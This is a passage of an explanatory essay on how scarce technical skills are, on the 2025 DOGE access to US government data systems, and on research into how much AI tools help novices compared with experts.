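In 1945 a few thousand of the roughly 140 million people in the United States understood the atomic bomb. There is no agreed count of today's technical elite, and its size depends on the skill. Tens of millions of people write software for a living, but perhaps 20,000 build the most capable AI systems. Researchers know more about the skills of ordinary adults, because governments test them.

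### What the OECD tested

The largest such test is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. For the 2023 round, interviewers tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions, which include England and the Flemish part of Belgium and together have 673 million people of that age. The tests covered literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means solving problems that change while one works on them.

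The OECD places people and tasks on the same scale from 0 to 500, so a score shows which tasks a person can usually do. It then divides the scale into levels, most of them 50 points wide. Suppose, as an illustration, that a task shows a map on a tablet and asks people to plan a morning's driving:

- At Level 1, they can find the way from home to a school when the map shows little else.
- At Level 2, they can plan a trip of several steps with one goal, such as arriving by 8:30, and change the route if a message tells them plainly that a road has closed.
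- At Level 3, they can also fit in a parcel and get to work by nine while the traffic keeps changing, and can tell which changes matter.
- At Level 4, they can notice, among many irrelevant messages, that the parcel office is closing early, realise that this ruins the plan, and make a new one.

OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the average share of adults at each level:

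| Level | Adaptive problem solving | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Level 1 | 21.5% | 16.3% |
| Level 2 | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| Level 3 | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Level 4 | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| Level 5 | no such level | 1.7% |

In problem solving, 29% of adults scored at Level 1 or below, and in numeracy 25% did. In Finland, 13% reached the top level in problem solving, compared with fewer than 1% in Chile, Italy, South Korea, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia.

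The OECD measures inequality in adults' skills by the gap between the score that only the top tenth exceed and the score that the bottom tenth fall below. On average this gap was 119 points in problem solving and 144 in numeracy, or nearly three levels. The numeracy gap was more than 160 points in the United States, New Zealand, Portugal and Singapore, but less than 130 in Japan, Lithuania and Slovakia. Japan also had some of the highest scores, so a country can have high average skill without leaving many people far behind.

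Problem-solving skill varies considerably with family background. Adults with at least one university-educated parent scored 42 points higher than those whose parents had not finished upper secondary school, a gap of most of one proficiency level.

These scores give no sign of a gap in ability between people just above the Level 4 cutoff and those just below it, so they do not divide adults neatly into an elite and everyone else. The average in problem solving was 251 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 47. If the scores followed a perfect bell curve, about 5.5% of adults would reach Level 4 and about 30% would score at Level 1 or below, which is very close to what the OECD found. The bell shape comes partly from the way statisticians build such scales, and the 5% figure depends on where the OECD chose to set the Level 4 cutoff.

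### What the test leaves out

None of the tests covers programming or any other specialist skill. Someone who has never programmed could reach Level 4, and a good programmer might do badly at planning a morning's errands.

The first round of the survey, between 2011 and 2017, came closer to testing computer skills. In its test of "problem solving in technology-rich environments", people used things like email and spreadsheets. About a quarter of the people in that round took the survey on paper, so they could not do this part. OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* warns that the two problem-solving tests measure different things, so their results are not comparable. The results therefore cannot show whether adults have become better or worse at solving problems.

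Among the 27 countries and economies in both rounds of the OECD's adult skills survey, average numeracy rose in 8, fell in 7 and stayed about the same in 12. The gap between the top and bottom tenths widened in 13 of the 27, often because scores fell among the weakest adults.

Multiplying the OECD average of 5.0% by 673 million adults gives about 34 million at the top level, but this is only a rough figure because the average gives every country the same weight. Estonia, with fewer than a million adults of working age, counts for as much as the United States, with about 200 million. This can cause large errors. For example, 13% of Finland's roughly 3.4 million people aged 16 to 65 are at the top level, compared with fewer than 1% of Italy's 37 million or so. Applying the simple average of 7% to the two countries together would give almost 3 million top performers, but the real number is at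 most about 0.8 million. Errors of this kind partly cancel out across 31 countries.

### People who write code

Household surveys are the best source on how many people can program, though they ask people whether they have written code in the past three months rather than testing them. According to Eurostat's *Young people* (2024), 7% of people in the European Union aged 16 to 74 said in 2023 that they had, as did 13% of those aged 16 to 29. The EU has about 330 million people aged 16 to 74, so about 23 million had written some code.

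Most people who write code are not professionals. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that the EU had a little over 10 million information and communications technology (ICT) specialists in 2025, or 5% of everyone with a job. That figure comes from a labour force survey and includes many people who do not program, such as network technicians. At least half of the people who write code must therefore be students, hobbyists or people in other jobs.

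Asking people whether they have recently written code is a crude measure of skill. It counts a schoolgirl who copied ten lines of Python in class last week but not an excellent programmer who retired last year. AI tools that write programs on request make the answers harder to interpret, though so far they have not changed the figures much. The Lisbon Council's *Individuals who wrote code in a programming language by sex (2025)* shows, from Eurostat data, that between 2023 and 2025 the share of men aged 16 to 29 who had written code rose from 18% to 19%, and the share of women from 8% to 9%.

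By their late teens, boys are more likely than girls to have written code. Among internet users aged 16 to 19, 19.8% of boys and 10.0% of girls had done so, according to Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026). Girls were ahead in word processing, editing photos and combining text and pictures in documents. The differences between countries are even larger. In the 2023 survey, 31% of young men in the Netherlands had written code, compared with 4% in Bulgaria.

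Outside Europe the data are much poorer. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, collects figures from national surveys that ask similar questions. Its 2018 report, as summarised by infoDOCKET (2018), found that 4% of people wrote programs in a specialist language. ITU's *Skills development remains crucial to connect the unconnected* (2021) reports that more than 10% of people had written a program in the previous three months in only 15% of countries with data. The Government of Bangladesh's *Indicator Information* page, which tracks the country's progress on UN goals, gives the share of people who write programs as 0.1% nationally and 0.3% in towns and cities.

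The ITU's newer reports contain little information about programming, because the agency now groups activities into five broad areas. Anyone who has done one activity in an area is counted as having "basic" skills in it, and anyone who has done two as having skills "above basic". Programming falls under digital content creation, along with much easier activities such as making slides. In the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), 59% of internet users have at least basic skills in content creation, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how many can write a program. Only about 50 countries supply comparable figures even on these broad areas, and they are probably not typical, since 92% of people are online in the median country among them.

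### Software developers

Companies that sell research or tools to software developers publish estimates of how many there are. These estimates differ by a factor of more than ten:

- JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* puts the number of professional developers at 20.8 million in 2025. JetBrains makes programming tools.
- Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives a total of 27 million.
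- SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) gives 48.4 million, including amateurs.
- GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) counts more than 225 million. GitHub is a website, owned by Microsoft, where people store and share code.

GitHub's number is the easiest to explain because it counts accounts. In Bhatia's (2026) interview, *We see more developers building and pushing way more projects*, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, called them "users". GitHub leaves out spam accounts and the bots it can identify, but it includes students and people who signed up once to download something, and it counts some people twice. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's (2026) summary of the report, 38.3 million of these developers are in the United States, which would be about one American adult in seven. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts fewer than 2 million people employed as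 software developers.

SlashData bases its estimate on activity on GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, along with official employment figures. It then adjusts the estimate using its own surveys, each of more than 10,000 developers, and reweights the answers because some kinds of developer are more likely to reply than others. The method is sensible, but SlashData sells market research and doesn't publish the details of its weighting.

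The estimates are closer when they count only professionals, but they still differ. *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* (Bilic Arar, 2025) reports that SlashData counted 36.5 million professionals at the beginning of 2025, compared with JetBrains' 20.8 million. SlashData's count also grew faster, rising by two-thirds in three years from 21.8 million, while JetBrains' rose by a fifth between 2022 and 2025. The companies may differ on whether to count, say, an analyst who writes code for part of the day as a developer, and growth in jobs of that kind could widen the gap between their estimates.

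Both series show the skill spreading. JetBrains estimated that there were 14.1 million professional developers in 2019, and its estimate grew by almost half over the next six years, several times faster than the world's population.

### Security workers and AI researchers

The usual figure for people who protect computer systems comes from ISC2, an association that trains and certifies them. In 2024 it estimated that there were about 5.5 million worldwide and that employers needed another 4.8 million. ISC2 combined official statistics with a survey open to people who work on security only part of the time, so the total includes many general IT staff. ISC2 also benefits if employers believe there is a shortage, because it sells training. Far fewer people can find a previously unknown flaw in a well-defended system and write software to exploit it. Many of them work for intelligence agencies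 or criminals, and no one has a reliable count.

AI researchers are easier to count because they publish. For a 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts, the group that used Pizarro as a precedent, collected the names of everyone who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2022. It found email addresses for about 20,000 people, or 92% of them, which implies a total of about 22,000. The list included many students with a single paper and left out engineers who train large models but never publish. It is also out of date, since submissions to NeurIPS, one of the biggest of these conferences, rose from about 10,000 in 2022 to more than 21,000 in 2025.

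Frontier AI companies do not publish how many technical staff they have. In 2025, press reports gave OpenAI about 3,000 employees and Google DeepMind about 6,000, including lawyers, salespeople and others who do not build models. Both companies have grown quickly since then, and they have several competitors, so a reasonable guess for 2026 is 20,000 technical staff across all frontier companies. The true number could easily be half or twice that.

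The number of people who work on a single model varies widely. Google named more than 3,000 authors on its 2025 report about Gemini 2.5, while the Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 on its report about R1, a model that came fairly close to the best American ones of the time. Companies decide whom to list, and Google may list contributors more generously. But DeepSeek's list suggests that a few hundred people can build a model near the frontier if they also have the computing power.

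### Shares of the world's adults

ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) estimates that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world's population, use the internet, which implies a total population of about 8 billion. About three-quarters of all people are aged 15 or over, so there are also about 6 billion adults. The 20.8 million professional developers in JetBrains' estimate are therefore about 0.35% of adults, or one in about 290.

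| Group | Estimated number | Share of adults | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub accounts (GitHub) | 225 million | 3.8% | 27 |
| All developers (SlashData) | 48.4 million | 0.8% | 120 |
| Professional developers (JetBrains) | 20.8 million | 0.35% | 290 |
| Security workers (ISC2) | 5.5 million | 0.09% | 1,100 |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2022 (AI Impacts) | 22,000 | 0.0004% | 270,000 |
| Technical staff at frontier AI companies (guess) | 20,000 | 0.0003% | 300,000 |

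Many people belong to more than one of these groups, so adding the rows gives no useful total. The shares are also much higher in rich countries. Even a large error in these estimates would not change the general picture. If frontier companies really had 60,000 technical staff, they would be one adult in 100,000. Surveys can easily miss a group that small, and the OECD could easily have tested its 160,000 adults without including any of them.

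This helps explain why South Korea does so poorly on the OECD's problem-solving test although two of its companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the world's memory chips. An industry like that needs only a few tens of thousands of very good engineers, who hardly affect the average of a country with about 50 million people.

### What scarcity means for power

When so few people have a skill, almost nobody else can check their work. A parliament of 500 adults chosen at random from the world's population would include between two and four software developers. Only about one in 550 such parliaments would include an author from the leading AI conferences. Almost every member would be in the position of Weber's dilettante facing the expert. Real parliaments can hire advisers, as the Senate committee did when it spent weeks learning nuclear physics in 1945, but the advisers come from the same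 small group.

ITU (2025) notes that less-educated internet users often lack the skills to stay safe online, which makes them easier targets for scams. Scammers have real power over their victims, but it usually extends only to the victims' savings and does not become authority over a country.

A small group can find it easier to act together because its members can know and trust one another. It is also easier to watch, buy off or arrest, as Stalin's government showed with a group of engineers about as large as the one guessed to work at frontier AI companies today.

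Scarcity alone does not make people depend on a skill either. Very few people can read Sumerian, but hardly anyone else needs them to. A hospital that cannot open its patients' records urgently needs a computer engineer, but it may have thousands to choose from.

A group as small as one in 300,000 can help rule a country if it has the right positions, as the Indian Civil Service did. Position also mattered in San Francisco in July 2008, when Terry Childs, the engineer who ran the network that carried much of the city government's data, refused to give his managers the passwords. Thousands of engineers elsewhere knew how to run such a network, but only Childs could get into this one. The network kept working, though nobody else could change anything on it. The police arrested Childs, and he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail. A judge later sentenced him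 to four years in prison.

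## The DOGE engineers inside US government computer systems, 2025

Terry Childs could lock San Francisco's managers out of a network because only he had the passwords. In early 2025 a small group of technologists gained access to much larger systems that the US government uses to pay its bills, keep personnel files and record who has a Social Security number. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which despite its name was a unit of the White House.

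### The order and the people

President Donald Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Judge Denise Cote later set out the order's terms in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Trump renamed the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists founded in 2014, as the US DOGE Service. He also set up a temporary organisation within it that would close on 4 July 2026. Every agency had to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically including an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel specialist. Agency heads had to give the service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

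Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, directed DOGE in its first months. In March 2025 he said that about 100 people worked for DOGE, in a government with more than 2 million civilian employees. Several came from his companies. His formal position was unclear. Government lawyers told a court in February that he was an adviser with no authority to make decisions himself, but two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

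### Reading and changing payments at the Treasury

The engineers' power depended partly on what their accounts let them do. If a government database holds a retired postman's bank account number, someone with read-only access can see the number, while someone with read and write access can also replace it, so that the pension goes to somebody else. An administrator can often do both, and can also open accounts for other people and install new code. Some administrators can delete the backups and the logs that record who did what.

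The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than 88% of all federal payments, according to the Treasury inspector general's audit *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). For most payments, one official at the agency that owes the money enters the details and a second official approves them.

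The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that two DOGE employees, A and B, had access to these systems (*Department of Government Efficiency*, 2026). Employee A had no account but could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and look over their shoulders, which left no log of what A saw. Employee B could view, copy and print data in three systems, and could read copies of the source code for three.

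In February 2025 the press reported that B could alter the payment systems, while the Treasury said B's access was read-only. The auditors found that on 31 January an administrator, confused by a request that had changed several times, had given B's account permission to change data in one system. The bureau corrected this the next day, and B had not used the system in the meantime.

A could not log in but had more authority than B. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left at the end of January after a dispute with Musk's allies over access to the payment systems. The department later gave Lebryk's duties to A. One of the team's projects was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review, which was more a matter of policy than engineering.

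B did break the bureau's rules by emailing two DOGE staff at another agency an unencrypted file with the names and payments of more than 350 people. The bureau discovered this only when it examined B's laptop after B resigned on 6 February. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 safeguards that GAO checked.

### Administrators at the personnel office

DOGE's access went further at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on tens of millions of past, present and would-be federal employees. The records include bank details, health insurance and security clearances. On the evening of 20 January, OPM's computer staff received what one of them called a "911-esque call" asking them to give six people access. The usual paperwork arrived more than a week later. By 7 February, 17 DOGE staff and three new OPM leaders each had administrator rights to at least one system.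 One of the DOGE staff was 19 and another was 21.

Charles Ezell, OPM's acting director, told staff there were no immediate plans to change anything, but that the newcomers might have to move quickly. Some of OPM's database administrators lost their access at about the same time. On 6 February, the day *The Washington Post* published an article about DOGE's access to OPM records, the agency's chief information officer, Gregory Hogan, ordered that the administrators' access be restored. He also began to withdraw the DOGE engineers' access to two personnel systems, and wrote that the engineers had never needed it.

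OPM's logs suggest that only four of the 20 people had used their administrator rights by 6 March, though Cote found errors in the audit. The recorded changes included pop-up reminders of a hiring freeze in the government's hiring software. DOGE staff also obtained data without logging in, because career employees extracted it for them. Names and addresses gathered this way went into a new system that sent mass emails to federal workers, including an offer to resign. About 154,000 employees had accepted such offers by the summer.

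Cote ordered limits on DOGE's access in June 2025. On 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally lets agency employees see personal records only if their work requires it. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, she found that OPM had granted the access largely in case DOGE needed it for later projects. OPM investigated and found no evidence that anyone had taken the plaintiffs' data out of its systems. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy.

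### Social Security and the courts

The Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits, and its main file covers nearly everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. On 20 March 2025, after two unions and an advocacy group sued, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland barred DOGE staff from the agency's personal data. In April she replaced that order with a longer-lasting one that let DOGE staff see anonymised data if they had training and background checks, and individual records if they explained in writing why they needed those records.

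The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend Hollander's order, arguing that DOGE needed the data to find fraud and mistaken payments. The court agreed on 6 June in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025), with three of its nine justices dissenting. By then, Hollander's two orders had restricted DOGE for 78 days. The majority gave almost no reasons beyond the usual legal test and did not rule on whether the access was lawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the government had shown no harm from waiting. She noted that fraud reviews at the agency normally began with anonymised data and moved to personal records only where something looked suspicious.

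Some of what the government had told Hollander turned out to be wrong. Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*, a lawyer for the unions, sent the appeals court a notice in which the Justice Department corrected the record:

- DOGE staff had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company's server that the agency had not approved, from 7 to 17 March 2025. The agency could not tell what was in the data or whether copies remained.
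- One DOGE employee searched personal records on the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's first order. The agency cut off the team's access at about noon.
- An employee signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency had found no evidence that he gave the group its data, but it referred two cases to the office that investigates political activity by federal employees.

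Whistleblowers have made more serious allegations. Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, complained in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied more than 300 million people's records to a poorly protected cloud server. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Luhby and Sneed, 2026) reports that the agency denied this and that Borges left soon afterwards, calling his resignation involuntary. Another whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had kept copies of two databases and planned to share them with a private employer. The agency, the engineer and the company deny it, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). In March 2026 the agency's inspector general was reviewing a complaint about a former DOGE employee's possible misuse of agency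 data.

In April 2026 a federal appeals court set aside Hollander's order. MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* (2026) explains that the judges considered themselves bound by the Supreme Court's decision and had to use the evidence that Hollander had seen a year earlier. They called the government's admissions "alarming" but did not decide whether DOGE had acted lawfully. Hollander has since allowed the unions to demand documents and testimony from the government.

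### What skill added to the president's authority

The US Digital Service had much the same skills as DOGE for a decade but never had comparable power. By 2024 it had worked with 31 agencies. When it helped improve OPM's hiring software around 2020, a small team saw applicants' names and perhaps their email addresses. In 2025 several DOGE staff received administrator rights to the same software within days. The main difference was that the president had ordered agencies to open their systems and had appointed leaders willing to do it. According to a letter from its employees, White House interviewers asked the old service's staff about their political loyalties, and about a third of the staff lost their jobs on 14 February.

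Technical skill made a small group more useful to the president. An engineer who can search a database does not have to wait for an agency's managers to write a report, and may notice things the managers would rather hide. This weakened the advantage Weber thought officials had over their political masters. Technical skill also let DOGE work in many agencies at once. One 25-year-old at OPM joined teams at several other agencies and took part in staff cuts at three of them.

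But those staff cuts depended on the power to dismiss people, which came from the president and his appointees. At the United States African Development Foundation, a small aid agency, DOGE staff first described their work as modernising its computers. In March 2025 the agency's employees refused to let them into the building, and the DOGE staff came back the next day with US marshals.

Engineers could also misread data that career staff understood. In February 2025 Musk posted a table showing about 20 million people aged 100 or over whom the Social Security database did not list as dead, and suggested that this could be an enormous fraud. The agency's inspector general had reported the same problem of missing death records in 2023 and found that almost none of these people were receiving payments.

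The limits of Musk's own power became clear when he left the government at the end of May 2025. Within days he and Trump were quarrelling in public. Musk still had his companies and his fortune but no longer directed DOGE.

### The arguments and the results

Supporters of DOGE argue that voters elected a president who had promised to cut waste, and that he cannot do so if career officials decide which records his staff may see. Congress, which voters also elect, could remove him, and his term ends in January 2029, so DOGE's access did not amount to domination as defined here. Cote accepted that a new president should be able to pursue his priorities within the law. The government also won some of the lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge in Washington rejected the unions' challenge because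 they had not shown that the access was the kind of final decision they could challenge in court.

The old systems did need work. OPM reported in 2023 that outdated technology was holding it back, and the Treasury's inspector general found that the bureau had sent some duplicate payments abroad and accepted plainly invalid taxpayer numbers. OPM had processed retirement applications on paper in a former limestone mine for decades. It began to move them online in 2025, though it had started testing the online form before DOGE existed.

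Critics reply that the law limits what a president's staff may do between elections, and that the safeguards DOGE bypassed exist because one careless or dishonest administrator can do great damage. Cote also found no evidence that modernisation was the reason for the access. For *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, Hager (2025) interviewed Leland Dudek, who was then running the Social Security Administration. Dudek described the DOGE team as people "who didn't know what they were doing", and other insiders said the team had ignored urgent upgrades while looking for fraud.

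Savings were DOGE's most prominent promise. Musk had spoken of cutting $2 trillion, and DOGE's website eventually claimed $215 billion, according to CNN's *DOGE claims of saving $110 billion are incorrect and unreliable, watchdog says* (2026). GAO examined the $110 billion that DOGE attributed to ending contracts, grants and leases. According to National Law Review's *GAO Finds DOGE's "Wall of Receipts" Savings Claims Don't Hold Up* (2026), DOGE listed 13,476 contracts as terminated, but GAO found no termination for 44.9% of them and could not check another 13.8%. That leaves about 5,600 contracts. One contract, with claimed savings of $1.7 billion, continued unchanged after the Defense Department objected to ending it.

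The Department of Homeland Security, working with DOGE, estimated that it had avoided $10.5 billion in costs by cancelling all or part of nearly 440 contracts. It then spent $1.7 billion in 2025 on other contracts to meet the same needs, according to FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026). Nobody has a reliable figure for DOGE's total savings, though GAO did not conclude that there were none. Federal spending rose to about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Much of it goes on pensions, health care and interest, which the government must pay unless Congress changes the law.

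### After July 2026

The temporary organisation closed on 4 July 2026, and the White House does not plan a final report on its work, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Says DOGE 'Wall of Receipts' Contains Inaccurate Savings Estimates* (2026). The US DOGE Service still exists, which was one reason Cote refused to treat the OPM case as over. By April only five of the DOGE staff in that case still worked at OPM, but others had moved into permanent government posts, including Sam Corcos, who is now the Treasury's chief information officer.

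GAO still cannot say how much access DOGE had across the government. For its report *DOGE* (2026), published in September, GAO asked six more agencies. Four reported that their teams had used more than 23 systems but gave too little information to show what the teams could do in them, and the other two did not answer. In October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about whether DOGE must release records of its part in dismissing federal workers.

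## What AI does for people without technical training

The DOGE engineers were useful to the president partly because they could search a government database without anyone's help. A person who has never programmed can now ask an AI model to write that kind of search. If AI does the same for most technical work, a technical elite will lose some of its advantage. But the gap will widen if skilled people get more out of the same tools. Researchers have run experiments on both possibilities since 2023, but the results go out of date quickly because the models usually improve before publication.

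### Support agents and experienced programmers

The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), found that novices gained the most from AI assistance. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a business software company, which gave them an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that read each chat and suggested replies. Agents received it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

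Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled ones resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. Weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones, which suggests that the assistant was spreading the best agents' methods.

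Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a stricter test from early 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The company chose at random which of 5,940 support agents would have an AI assistant for four weeks. Customers' ratings rose by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The weaker agents gained most here too. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. Agents handled several chats at once, and the best ones seem to have kept each customer waiting longer when they used the assistant. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so even the best had little experience.

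Support chats are short and resemble one another, which makes it easier for a model to suggest a good reply. Work on a large program is different, and in early 2025 AI seemed to slow experts down. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

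METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, but either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

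By early 2026 technical workers reported much bigger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. They estimated that the value of their work had risen less, by a median factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an attractive chart display in an hour instead of a week, but have little need for it. Participants in METR's first trial greatly overestimated their gains, so these estimates may be too high as well. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates.

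Some specialists still gain little from AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of industry trials with an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself. The engineers did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce software that worked better. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason, and the code they wrote with AI was better on the second day than on the first.

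### Getting a result and judging it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers many people who cannot program, a group the trials of programmers did not include. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its programming agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

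Anthropic's strictest measure of success requires solid evidence, such as code that passes its tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met this measure 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Knowledge of the subject mattered much more than occupation. An accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow counts as an expert at that task. People Anthropic classed as novices at their task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of the rest.

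Claude itself judged from each transcript how expert the person was and whether the session had succeeded, so a session that happened to go smoothly could make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and similar value to reduce such distortions, but it could not check whether anyone later used the code.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows what novices can miss. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm, using the same AI agent. The data did not record who had left, so everyone first had to come up with a reasonable substitute measure.

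The agent tended to define the outcome it was predicting in a circular way. For example, it might count anyone who sends few emails as having left, then use the number of emails to predict who leaves. The prediction would be almost perfect, but the firm would learn nothing from it. Eleven of the 20 submissions had a flaw of this kind.

Half of the 12 novices produced a complete working program with example results, but only two of the eight experts did, because the experts spent more of their time checking. When asked afterwards about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Two designers who handed in everything the task asked for scored zero on these questions, as did three experts who left nearly everything to the agent. Two experts but no novices noticed that their model was circular. People who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their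 work was no better.

The study had 20 people, so its exact percentages mean little, and Ma and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. The circular flaw is easy to verify, but another AI model did not reliably catch it. The researchers had that model give provisional marks, and human graders had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had missed this flaw.

In some fields, novices who use AI may add little themselves. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments difficult biology problems to solve on computers. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from 2025. The group with AI was about four times as accurate. The researchers had experts' scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts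 had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

Yet the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. A novice can therefore beat an expert on the test and still make the model's answers worse. That novice has no good way to tell which answers to accept, and in practice the skill belongs to the model.

Laboratory work is harder to hand over to AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, over eight weeks of practical work. Half had AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with AI got somewhat further through the intermediate steps, so the models may have helped a little. Both groups rated YouTube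 as the most helpful resource. Newer models might do better, but a novice still has to learn to handle the equipment.

### Learning with AI

If people learned a skill while AI helped them use it, the gap in understanding would close with time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using a Python library new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

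Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI model's work. The AI users were not significantly faster either, because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Participants who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, averaged between 65% and 86%, while those who left the writing or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. But participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones may simply have learned more. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A stronger model would probably save more time, but it might also give people less reason to read the code.

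*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found, in a logic-puzzle experiment, that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and that they asked more often when help was cheap. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. Two users could produce equally good programs with AI even though only one had become a better programmer. Yao's evidence suggests that supervised contests that ban AI can reveal the difference. Without such tests, outsiders may not notice a loss of skill for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that data on AI use mostly record people applying skills they already have, and cannot show whether they are learning new ones.

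AI can also teach well when a teacher organises the lessons around it. In late 2025 Google and the education organisation Fab AI ran a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). For eight weeks, pupils in half of the 48 mathematics classes worked in pairs with an AI tutor for part of their lessons. Only 2% of the tutor's messages gave a direct solution, while 76% asked guiding questions. An outside organisation set the tests.

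Pupils in the tutored classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that.

The estimated benefit was larger for stronger pupils, rising by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial mathematical skill. By that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. Google notes that new educational tools often widen gaps of this kind. The tutor may have helped these pupils catch up with children in richer countries while increasing the differences within their own classrooms.

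The AI assistant made up for missing skill because a weak support agent could send a good reply without knowing why it was good. But pupils had to understand the AI tutor's question before it could help them, and those who already knew more mathematics or read better had an advantage.

### Who uses AI

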